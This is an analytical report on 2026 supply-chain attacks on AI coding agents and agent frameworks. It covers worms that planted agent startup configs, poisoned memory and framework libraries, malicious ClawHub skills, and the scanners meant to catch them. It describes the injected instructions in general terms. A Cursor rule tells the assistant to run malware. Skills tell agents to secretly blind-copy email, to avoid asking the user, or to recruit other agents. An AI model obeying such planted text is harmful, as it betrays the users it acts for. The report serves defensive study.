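On 29 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four npm packages that developers use to build SAP business software. The packages had roughly 570,000 combined weekly downloads. In Snyk's timeline, the first victim's data appeared on GitHub less than six minutes after the first release. StepSecurity reported the problem about two hours later, and the attackers published two more malicious versions ten minutes after that. SAP traced the breach to a release workflow that could publish without approval.

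The malware, Mini Shai-Hulud, stole credentials much as the original Shai-Hulud had, but it also had a new way to keep running. Claude Code lets a project include a configuration file with commands to run whenever a session starts, which developers use for tasks such as preparing a test environment. The malware used stolen GitHub tokens to add such a file, with a command that relaunched the malware, to every repository the tokens could modify. It also added a second file that did the same whenever someone opened the folder in VS Code. Anyone who later downloaded the project and opened it in either tool could be infected without installing a malicious package.

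Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes a variant that also edited the agents' settings in the developer's home folder. The variant added its own command after any existing ones, so the developer's setup still worked. Removing the infected package would not remove that command.

Claude Code itself runs the command when the session opens, before the model has read anything, so the model cannot refuse. That would give an attacker who had studied Nx a good reason to switch methods, though nobody has shown that these attackers reasoned that way.

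The plain-script objection takes a different form here, because the payload was a script and the agent only launched it. Developers' tools already had other places to hide such a command. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) lists VS Code and three package managers alongside the agents. Agents added another place, one that developers visit many times a day. Tenable argues that agent configuration is unusually attractive to attackers because developers trust it, tools run it automatically and models treat it as authoritative. Few teams review these files as carefully as their code. Agents also made malicious commits somewhat easier to disguise. Mini Shai-Hulud committed its files under a Claude identity as routine dependency updates, and in a project where an agent really does make such commits, a reviewer might not examine them closely.

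### Miasma, June 2026: infection without a package

The group TeamPCP published Mini Shai-Hulud's code, and by 1 June somebody was using a variant called Miasma against Red Hat's npm packages, according to Aikido (2026). Dataminr (2026) thinks an attacker other than TeamPCP was probably behind it. On 3 June, the worm hit 57 more npm packages and began writing to source repositories on GitHub with no package involved.

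SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a maintainer's case in which the worm infected five repositories in 49 seconds. The worm added the malware and five small triggers for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the project's test command. Downloading the code was safe, but opening it in one of these tools could start the malware. SafeDep found more than 120 affected repositories, including one of Microsoft's, where the attacker had backdated the change to 2020. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

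Only the Cursor trigger depended on a model following an instruction. It was a project rule telling the assistant to run the file as part of setup, so it was a prompt injection that came with the source code. The Claude Code and Gemini triggers were automatic commands, as in April. The VS Code trigger and the test command could have started the worm without any of the agents. The agent triggers increased the number of people who would set it off, but SafeDep gives no breakdown of which triggers fired.

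SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that 86 of 123 infected repositories still contained the malware on 11 June, six days after SafeDep published a list of them. Some owners had cleaned the main branch but missed copies on other branches. Nearly all the malicious changes carried the real maintainer's name and an old date, so searching for a suspicious author would not have found them.

The maintainer in SafeDep's example had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May. The worm still got in with a GitHub token from January, because he had never revoked the underlying authorisation. SafeDep thinks the attackers probably stole the token through the TanStack compromise, in which malicious packages carried valid attestations.

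On 9 June, an unknown person published what they claimed was Miasma's full code. Dataminr found that it listed 15 coding agents as targets, though investigators had seen planted files for only three. The attacks on some of the others may be untested. The code also checks whether the victim has revoked the stolen GitHub tokens and, if so, starts deleting files. Victims therefore need to remove the malware before they revoke anything, even though the usual instinct is to revoke first.

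AI refusals had protected some victims of the Nx attack. Some of the later infected packages began with a block of text about nuclear and biological weapons, which Dataminr and Tenable think the attackers added to make AI-based malware scanners refuse to read further. Tenable advises treating a scanner's refusal as a warning and sending the file to a different kind of scanner.

### What the agent makers changed

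After the August attack, Nx moved to trusted publishing, required a person to approve each release, and added attestation checks to its editor extension. The agents' makers have changed less, and most of their published fixes address specific flaws that researchers reported.

The agents' main safeguard is a prompt asking whether the user trusts a folder. After a report from Check Point Research, Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompt to warn that a project's MCP settings could run commands. According to Adversa AI, version 2.1 replaced that warning with a generic safety question that does not mention MCP. This looks like a step backwards, since a user who doesn't know that a project can run commands has little reason to say no. Adversa AI found similarly vague wording in GitHub's Copilot CLI.

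Other fixes closed ways around the safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let malicious code escape Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted area for running commands. The code could create a settings file whose commands would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started (Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6858 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2026)). According to Rapid7, version 2.1.84 fixed a later flaw that let a malicious repository skip the trust prompt if the attacker could guess the location of a folder the user already trusted. In June 2026, Amazon fixed a related weakness in the software behind Amazon Q. Commands in a project's configuration could run automatically once the user had trusted the folder (AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026)).

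These fixes do little against a worm that adds a file to a project the developer trusted months ago. Snyk found that Microsoft had received a report of the VS Code trigger 16 days before the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, and had closed the report because it considered the trust prompt sufficient. Anthropic had received a report of the Claude Code trigger 12 days before the attack and had not replied when Snyk wrote. Tenable advises projects to review changes to agent configuration as they would review code, and to have their pipelines stop if one of these files changes unexpectedly.

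## MemOS and Microsoft Agent Framework, autumn 2026: compromised parts for building agents

The worms of 2025 and 2026 sent instructions to coding agents that developers had already installed. Many organisations also build their own agents from public libraries, for instance to answer customers or process invoices. One library might call the language model while another stores what the agent has learned. These libraries run inside the finished agent, so a malicious version can access whatever the agent can.

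Attackers compromised at least four libraries for building agents in 2026: LiteLLM in March, MemOS in September, Tensorlake in October and Microsoft Agent Framework in November. Only the MemOS attack made much use of how agents work. The other three were mostly ordinary credential theft.

### What a memory library does

A language model does not by itself retain earlier conversations. A memory library saves notes after each run and searches them when the next request arrives. If an employee asks the company's agent to draft a reply to a supplier, the library finds the notes about that supplier and adds them to the model's input. The library normally needs access to the employee's request to search for the relevant notes.

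MemOS, made by MemTensor, is an open-source library of this kind. According to Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers compromised two of its packages. The npm package is a plugin that connects the OpenClaw agent to MemTensor's memory service, and the PyPI package, MemoryOS, is for Python programs.

### From a maintainer's account to two registries

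The attackers committed their code to MemTensor's repositories through a maintainer's GitHub account, according to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). It is still unclear how they got into that account. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises SafeDep's finding that some of the commits made the project's release pipelines leak its npm and PyPI publish tokens. Write access to the source code was therefore enough to publish packages, as it had been at Nx a year earlier.

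The malicious versions appeared on 23 September between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. On npm, versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin were malicious, while 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, so a user's exposure depended on which version an update fetched. 林 thinks the attackers were trying out improvements to their payload.

PyPI quarantined the Python project, but the malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News reported on the attack later that day. npm users were therefore exposed for longer than the three and a half hours over which the versions appeared.

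### Why the malware ran at each memory lookup

The attackers didn't use an install script, so npm's new default of blocking such scripts could not stop their plugin. The plugin launched a hidden program whenever the agent's gateway, the process that runs the agent, started, and each time the plugin looked up a memory. The Python package launched the same program as soon as an application loaded the library.

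Because the program started with the agent, it had access to the environment variables of the agent's process. It searched these and the machine's files for credentials, including those for cloud services, source-code hosts and package registries, and sent what it found to the attackers' server.

The malicious program ran at each lookup, and StepSecurity, quoted by The Hacker News, found that the plugin passed the text of the user's prompt directly to it. This makes the attack worse in one respect than ordinary credential theft, because a company can replace a stolen key but can't take back a contract or a medical question that somebody typed into its agent. The person who typed it may also be a customer who never installed anything.

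It is less certain that the attackers received any prompts. 林 writes that passing on the text leaks sensitive data, but StepSecurity found only that the program on the victim's machine received the prompt. Descriptions of what the program collected for its server focus on credentials. Anyone who ran an affected version should probably assume that their prompts were sent to the attackers too, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the keys.

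### Code for spreading, but no known spread

The program also contained code for spreading as a worm. SafeDep found that it had templates for installing itself in npm packages, Python packages and GitHub's automated workflows, as well as a way to receive signed tasks from the attackers. The program collected publish tokens, so on some machines it had the credentials it would need to spread.

林 reported on 26 September that nobody had seen it spread to other projects. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later report that it has, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't spread. An attacker could also use a stolen publish token by hand months later, and the result might not be connected with MemOS.

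### Microsoft Agent Framework: two releases in 33 minutes

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source framework for building and coordinating agents. Its main Python package, agent-framework, is a meta-package that mostly serves to install the framework's other packages together. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI. The times below are combined from three reports: *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), from the security company Wiz; Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised*; and Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

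| 17 November (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20:35 | Version 1.26.1 appears on PyPI |
| 21:08 | Version 1.26.2 appears |
| By 21:13 | Version 1.26.1 is gone, and 1.26.2 is the newest release |
| Between about 21:20 and 21:30 | Version 1.26.2 is gone too |

Endor Labs detected each version within three minutes, but the first stayed up for over half an hour, and by the time it was gone the second had replaced it. The exposure lasted between 45 and 55 minutes in total, compared with eight hours for Cline. A project that waits even a day before accepting new versions would have avoided both versions.

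The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week. At that rate, people and build systems would have downloaded it roughly 200 times during the window, including some downloads of older versions.

The malware used a Python feature that runs code from certain files whenever Python starts. Starting any Python program in the same environment was therefore enough to trigger it (Le Monde Informatique, *Microsoft Agent Framework*, 2026). This included pip, the tool that installs Python packages, so a developer could trigger the malware without running an agent or even loading Agent Framework.

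### What the malware collected

The malware mainly targeted Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and build pipelines. It took environment variables whose names suggested they held secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry. It also read credential files and searched the environments of other running processes. On Azure machines, it requested access tokens for 12 services. Azure issues these tokens to a program based on where it is running, without requiring a password.

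The second version also targeted GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, where it requested the kind of signed identity token used in trusted publishing. If an organisation's Azure account trusted the pipeline, the attacker could exchange this token for access without finding a stored secret.

Such tokens also complicate the cleanup. SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), pointed out that replacing stored secrets does not affect credentials the malware had newly requested. These normally expire soon, but an attacker could use them before then, so victims also have to check their cloud logs.

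The attacker's choice of a collection point limited the damage. The malware sent everything to a free public service for inspecting web requests, which accepts at most 100 requests per address. Read confirmed that the address was on the free tier and had captured no more than 50 requests as of the evening of the attack. Infected machines could still have been reporting then, but the limit would have kept the total to 100. The number of victims whose data got through was probably lower than the number of requests, because one machine could send several. But a single request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account, its pipelines and its packages.

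### How the attacker got publishing access

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker was able to publish under Microsoft's name. Read found several signs that version 1.26.1 had not come through the normal release process. The public repository had no matching release, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Version 1.26.1 consisted of one file instead of the usual two, and it relied on the previous version of the core package, which normally comes out together with a matching version. PyPI served it anyway, much as npm had served the versions of Nx and Cline that lacked attestations.

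Someone with a stolen publish token or control of a maintainer's PyPI account could have left these signs. Attackers used a stolen publish token earlier in 2026 to compromise durabletask, another Microsoft Python package, but Read has not linked the two incidents.

Microsoft's account leaves the question open. Taylor (2026) writes in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that someone uploaded the two versions without authorisation and that the malicious code was in the packages, not the repository. Tadros (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline* that Microsoft had nevertheless made the repository private on 18 November. Taylor calls this a necessary precaution and says the repository will stay closed until Microsoft is confident that reopening it is safe. Le Monde Informatique reported on 1 December that there was still no reopening date.

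The closure suggests that Microsoft had not ruled out access to the repository or its pipeline, though the company has not said so. It also means users can no longer compare a package with its current public source.

Microsoft advises anyone who installed either version to treat the machine, container or build job as compromised, replace every credential it could access and rebuild from a clean image. Taylor warns against simply going back to version 1.26.0 in the same environment. Removing the versions from PyPI did not remove copies from companies' internal mirrors and caches, so an organisation could keep installing the malware from its own servers. Everyone else should stay on version 1.26.0 until Microsoft gives further guidance.

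### LiteLLM and Tensorlake

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that stole credentials. One used the same Python startup feature as the later attack on Agent Framework. LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the breach began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build pipeline. Attackers had compromised Trivy shortly before, which apparently gave them the means to publish LiteLLM releases.

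Tensorlake's npm package connects programs to the company's cloud services, including sandboxes. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified version 0.5.144 as malicious on 8 October. Unlike the compromised Agent Framework versions, it was published through the project's own release process. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), StepSecurity found that someone pushed the malicious files to the main branch under a maintainer's name on 7 October, and that the project's workflow published them the next day. As with Amazon Q's extension, comparing the package with the repository would not have exposed the attack.

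This malware did use an install script. It stole the usual tokens and keys, along with the settings of coding agents such as Claude and Cursor, including the files that list their MCP servers. Those files often contain the credentials an agent uses to reach its tools. The worm could also republish the victim's packages and create Sigstore provenance for them.

### How much of this is particular to agents

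The clearest difference is access to prompts, though of these four attacks only the one on MemOS is known to have targeted them. A malicious date-parsing library in a web shop would seldom see what customers type, but a memory library receives what users type in normal use.

The concentration of credentials is more a matter of degree. An agent needs a key for its model and usually others for the databases, mailboxes and other services it uses. One process may hold all of them, and any library in that process can read them. 林 cites security experts who say attackers like agent software partly for this reason, and also because prompts contain sensitive data and AI project teams give little thought to threats from their dependencies. LiteLLM is a good example, since a company may use it specifically to manage keys for several model providers.

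Build pipelines have had the same problem for years, though. Aikido thinks the Agent Framework malware did the most harm in build pipelines, because any job that installed the package while it was compromised exposed everything the job could access. Any other compromised package would have done the same. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents hold more credentials than other business software.

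It is also unclear to what extent attackers are targeting agent libraries specifically. Tensorlake was hit by a campaign that had already compromised hundreds of npm packages, few of them related to agents, and the attackers seem to have reached LiteLLM because it used Trivy. The attacks on MemOS and Agent Framework look more deliberate. The MemOS attackers built their code into the plugin's memory lookups, and the Agent Framework attacker wrote malware for Azure users and disguised it as the framework's own diagnostics. But the Agent Framework attacker may have been more interested in Microsoft's cloud customers than in agents.

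None of the four attackers is known to have changed what an agent remembered, and the published accounts of MemOS describe only theft. But a memory library chooses text that the model reads before it acts, so a malicious version could add its own instructions, which the agent might mistake for something it had learned earlier.

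## ClawHub, 2026: poisoned skills in an agent marketplace

In early 2026, anyone could publish on ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend the OpenClaw agent, and nobody reviewed the uploads. Unlike in the MemOS attack, attackers didn't need to break into a maintainer's account. By the start of February, about one skill in eight was malicious. Nearly all of these came from a single campaign that spread ordinary password-stealing malware. ClawHub has since added several kinds of scanning, but researchers were still finding malicious skills there in May.

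### How ClawHub admitted skills

Peter Steinberger, a software engineer, released the agent in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 at Anthropic's request, and OpenClaw soon afterwards. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram. People use it to clear their inboxes, manage their calendars and buy things, so it often has access to their accounts.

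Because skills weren't reviewed, users had little to judge them by except their descriptions and download counts. In late January, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, showed that the download count meant little. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", advertised as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk. When somebody used it, it displayed a harmless message saying they had been hacked.

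O'Reilly then used a simple script to add about 4,000 fake downloads, which worked because ClawHub did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*. The article includes no figure for genuine downloads.

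O'Reilly doubts that permission prompts would have protected these users from a real attack. He told The Stack that OpenClaw asks for approval so often that people soon click "Allow" without reading.

Steinberger complained publicly that people were treating a free hobby project, less than three months old, like a multi-million-dollar business. But O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger had taken the reports seriously and started fixing the flaws at once. By 7 February, O'Reilly was OpenClaw's lead security adviser. In *Hijacking trust*, the security company Silverfort describes another flaw it found, which let anyone inflate a skill's count without limit.

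### The ClawHavoc campaign

Real attackers were already using the marketplace. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with help from his own OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones (Koi, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, 2026). Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc. Underhill summarised the findings on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026).

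The attackers offered skills that OpenClaw users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 28 were advertised as tools for keeping software up to date, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool.

These skills came with professional-looking documentation that told the user to install another program first, which was malware. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that could record their keystrokes. The attackers put it in a password-protected archive so antivirus programs could not scan its contents.

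Criminals have long used fake prerequisites on ordinary download pages, but an agent can make the trick more effective. Koi describes users who follow the installation instructions themselves, while *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that treats the instructions as part of its task and installs the program for the user. Both may have happened. O'Reilly had also warned that an agent influenced by a malicious skill might explain to its user why a dangerous step was necessary. None of these accounts reports how many people the campaign infected.

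The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two did the market searches they advertised, but each search also opened a backdoor. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Three called for a fake authentication program. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, where users keep keys, to an outside address.

On 2 February, a researcher at Snyk identified a malicious skill named after the marketplace, with 7,743 recorded downloads. ClawHub removed it the next day, but the attacker returned later that day with a slightly different name, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026). The download figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, since anyone could have inflated it.

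By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The new malicious ones included fake security scanners.

### Malicious programs and misleading instructions

A malicious skill can do damage through a program or through its written instructions alone. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, reported that attackers were using both methods in ClawHub skills. Some skills ran malware, and others quietly changed what the agent would do the next time it started.

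Liu and colleagues, who studied two other registries, give examples of misleading instructions. An email skill contained instructions for the agent to send blind copies of certain messages to an outside address and not to mention it. A skill for the chat service Slack contained an instruction that the agent must not use its tool for asking the user questions. The email skill needed no malware, because the agent was already authorised to send mail from the user's account.

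A minority of skills relied on such instructions alone. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 110 fetched and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override them without fetching code, and 8 did both.

The study classified only about a third of the 632 harmful elements it found in the 157 skills as attempts to manipulate the agent or extract data through its instructions. The main instruction file contained 84.2% of the elements, compared with 8.5% in scripts, but an instruction file can also contain commands and download links.

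ClawHavoc is hard to place in either group because a program did the damage, but the text persuaded a person or agent to install it. Guo and colleagues use one of its skills to illustrate prompt injection, but they report that prompt injection was nearly absent from the 703 malicious ClawHub skills they recovered. Of those skills, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite, so any estimate of how common text-based attacks are depends heavily on how fake prerequisites are classified.

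Guo and colleagues found that only 12 of the 703 real cases, or 1.7%, were attacks on the agent itself, not counting those treated as malware delivery. One skill added a command that ran at the start of every Claude Code session, as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm later did. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to recruit other agents to the same cause. This has no close equivalent in ordinary malware, but it seems to be rare so far.

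### 157 confirmed cases in two other registries

Liu and colleagues studied skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub repositories. The table shows how many skills remained after each stage, beginning with static checks, which examine a skill's files without running them.

| Stage | skills.rest | skillsmp.com | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 |
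| Flagged by the static checks | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 |
| Set off an alarm when run | No breakdown | No breakdown | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 |

One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand, across 15 industries. The 85 skills shared 26 identical lines of text, which included a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine, but they downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. Liu and colleagues think a registry could have caught the whole campaign with little effort by comparing new skills with one another.

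Few attackers disguised their code, and only 15 skills used the encoding tricks that malware scanners often look for. Far more skills, 115 in all, did something their descriptions left out, most often contacting an undisclosed server. One of these was a nearly exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that led the agent to upload the user's files. Liu and colleagues therefore consider comparing a skill's description with its behaviour the most productive single check.

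The real number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. The researchers sampled 413 of the 4,130 skills they had flagged but not confirmed, and found that 1.9% of the sample were attacks their tests had missed. If the rest are similar, there were about 80 more, which would raise the total by about half.

A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test. The study doesn't establish how many of these skills would have done harm. If all of them were malicious, the total would be around 4,100, or about 4% of the two registries. That seems very unlikely, because most of the 605 skills that set off an alarm but were not confirmed turned out to be harmless tools such as password managers. Still, the range shows how much the result depends on what happens to run during a test.

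The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

### Why the published rates differ

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than a quarter.

| Source of the figure | What it counted | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi, early February 2026 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% |
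| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | Skills confirmed as malicious in two other registries | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| An earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues | Skills with potentially risky patterns | No count | 26.1% |

The 26.1% figure measures something different from the other three. According to Liu and colleagues, that study could not separate malicious intent from developers' mistakes, or confirm that the suspicious code ran. It could include a skill whose honest author handled a password carelessly. The figure may be useful as an estimate of sloppy work, but not of the share of skills that attack their users.

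Koi's first rate of malicious skills is 75 times as high as the rate Liu's team found, mostly because of a single campaign, ClawHavoc. Without ClawHavoc's 335 skills, ClawHub had six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the 85 brand imitations, the other two registries had 72 among 98,295, or 0.07%. With both groups excluded, ClawHub's rate is only about three times as high.

One campaign had such a large effect because ClawHub was small and took uploads directly. A few hundred malicious skills could make up an eighth of its listings. The same 335 skills would have raised the rate of malicious skills in the much larger GitHub collection by only about a third of a percentage point.

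The measured share of malicious skills also depended on the date of the count. ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size in the two weeks after Koi's first count. The number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell from 11.9% to 7.7%.

The researchers also used different standards of proof. Yomtov validated the ClawHub findings himself and counted a skill as malicious if it had a fake prerequisite. Liu's team required suspicious behaviour when the skill ran. Their test may therefore have missed skills that did nothing until somebody installed a prerequisite, which were the most common type on ClawHub.

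Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub differ. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* reports 386. The security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk study that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills (1.9%). The counts use different dates, samples and units, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

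All of these rates describe listed skills, but a user's risk depends on which skills people install. Weighting the rates by downloads could adjust for this, but ClawHub's download counts were easy to fake.

### What ClawHub checks now

On 7 February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub computed a hash of the skill's files and looked for an earlier analysis. If there was none, it uploaded the files to VirusTotal, where a tool based on Google's Gemini model read the instructions and scripts and summarised what the skill did. Under the announced rules, ClawHub automatically approved skills that the tool rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

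OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in plain language would not match a virus signature. Attackers evaded the scans even more simply by putting the malware on a website instead of in the skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills, from two accounts, that sent users to a convincing fake website to download a supposed OpenClaw tool. VirusTotal found nothing harmful in the skills' own files.

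By May, ClawHub had its own audit system, ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawScan reviews each release's instructions, files and declared permissions, along with findings from several other scanners, now including VirusTotal as one of many.

According to OpenClaw, the audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested powers and contents fit together. Access to a mail account is a reasonable request from a skill that sends email but a suspicious one from a calculator. This check is close to the comparison that Liu's team recommended, and it suits skills better than a list of forbidden actions because many useful skills need credentials or have to run commands.

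ClawHub still allows open publishing. Its *Moderation and Account Safety* says signed-in users can report a skill, and the marketplace can hold releases, hide listings or act against accounts. Much of this moderation happens after a skill is public.

The new checks have not kept out every malicious skill. In June 2026, Unit 42 reported five that it had found between February and May and that ClawHub had not blocked. One account had published two skills for users of the charting site TradingView on 17 May, more than three months after Koi's report. Unit 42 lists them under malware from the ClawHavoc campaign. Other skills used the agent to carry out financial schemes, which some malware detection would not recognise.

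Five skills is a small number for a marketplace that, according to Guo and colleagues, has since grown to more than 64,000. But Unit 42 reported examples and did not estimate a rate, so its findings can't show whether ClawHub is now much safer than in February.

### How often the scanners are right

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. Their benchmark, MalSkillBench, contains 3,944 malicious skills, including 703 real cases from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model and kept only those that passed a test with a working agent. For the 4,000 harmless skills, they took the most downloaded ones on ClawHub.

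| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (37%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (16%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 (10%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

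Scanners that use a language model catch most malicious skills but also flag many harmless ones. They can analyze a skill's instructions and scripts together, but a harmless skill may install a helper program or request a key in much the same way as a malicious one. Scanners that look for known signs of malware raise few false alarms but miss most of the attacks in the benchmark.

Because malicious skills are rare, most of the skills flagged at these error rates would be harmless. In a registry of 100,000 skills, about 160 would be malicious at the rate Liu's team found. At the benchmark's rates, Sentry's scanner would catch 157 of them but also flag around 23,400 harmless skills, so only about one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious. VirusTotal would catch only 35 but raise only about 100 false alarms, so about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

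If 12% of the skills were malicious, as on ClawHub in early February, more than a third of the skills that Sentry's scanner flagged would be malicious. The scanner could therefore be very helpful during a large campaign but nearly unusable for automatic blocking when few skills are malicious. A registry could show warnings instead, but users who see a warning on every fourth skill will probably start to ignore them, much as O'Reilly described with permission prompts.

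In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, the strongest scanner, Sentry's, caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, and its main problem is false alarms. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Other scanners did get noticeably worse. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of attacks that involved malicious code but 74.8% of those made only of instructions, and Cisco's fixed rules caught just 18.7% of the instruction-only attacks.

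VirusTotal did far better on the 703 real cases alone, catching 87.9%. Most of those skills delivered recognisable malware, and it caught 99.3% of that type, but it caught only three of the 33 skills that stole credentials more directly. Two accounts had published 81% of the real cases, so a scanner could score well just by recognising a couple of campaigns. For a registry facing those same campaigns, 87.9% is arguably the relevant figure. It would be a poor guide to how well VirusTotal detects attacks once the attackers change their method, as they did soon after ClawHub began using it.

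The benchmark's text-only attacks include some that the test agent noticed and refused, so not all of them would have worked. The supposedly harmless skills had passed ClawHub's screening and ranked high in its download chart, but neither proves that a skill is safe, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

Guo and colleagues also tested 11 scanners built for ordinary packages or for prompt injection. The scanners that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless ones. Datadog's GuardDog, a package scanner, flagged only 49 harmless skills but caught just 15.4% of the malicious ones.

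### What a skill's own text can influence

A skill's author writes much of the material that others use to judge it. Agents choose skills by their descriptions, so a description's wording affects how often they select the skill. The name and description also help people find the skill, which is presumably why the ClawHavoc attackers published so many versions of a few popular ideas.

The text can also affect the security check, because language-model scanners have to infer a skill's purpose partly from it. OpenClaw says ClawScan also accepts notes in which publishers explain unusual behaviour. This is fair to honest publishers, whose skills may need surprising permissions, but it also lets dishonest ones supply an innocent explanation. A scanner can reduce the risk by checking such notes against the skill's files.

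Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports on a June 2026 experiment in which the security company AIR got a fake skill with a harmless payload past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's count, the skill reached 26,000 agents.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the experiment to *The Story of Skills*, a report that Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published on 22 June. They presented their skill as a way to design web pages with a Google tool. Its instructions would have been reasonable in an honest skill, and it contained no malicious code. But it relied on a documentation page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed that page after the skill had passed the checks.

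On GitHub, Hoppe found the skill's file, the request to add it to a public collection and the review of that request. The file was still available in September. These records show that the collection accepted the skill, but not how many agents used it. The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, which sells security products, and is best treated as the company's own estimate.

### Changes after the check

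AIR's skill passed because the harmful part did not exist when the scanners examined it. A simpler version of this problem had already appeared in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server on npm that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. About 15 versions worked as advertised. Then the developer released an update with one added line that copied every outgoing email to an outside address.

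A check at first submission would have correctly approved postmark-mcp, because nothing was wrong with it yet. The attack came in a later update from the package's own publisher, so no one had to steal a publish token. A signature would have shown users only that the update came from the same source as the earlier versions.

Attackers have since used updates to add malicious code to skills on a larger scale. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on research by the security company Zenity. The attackers cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though a download count is weak evidence of the number of victims.

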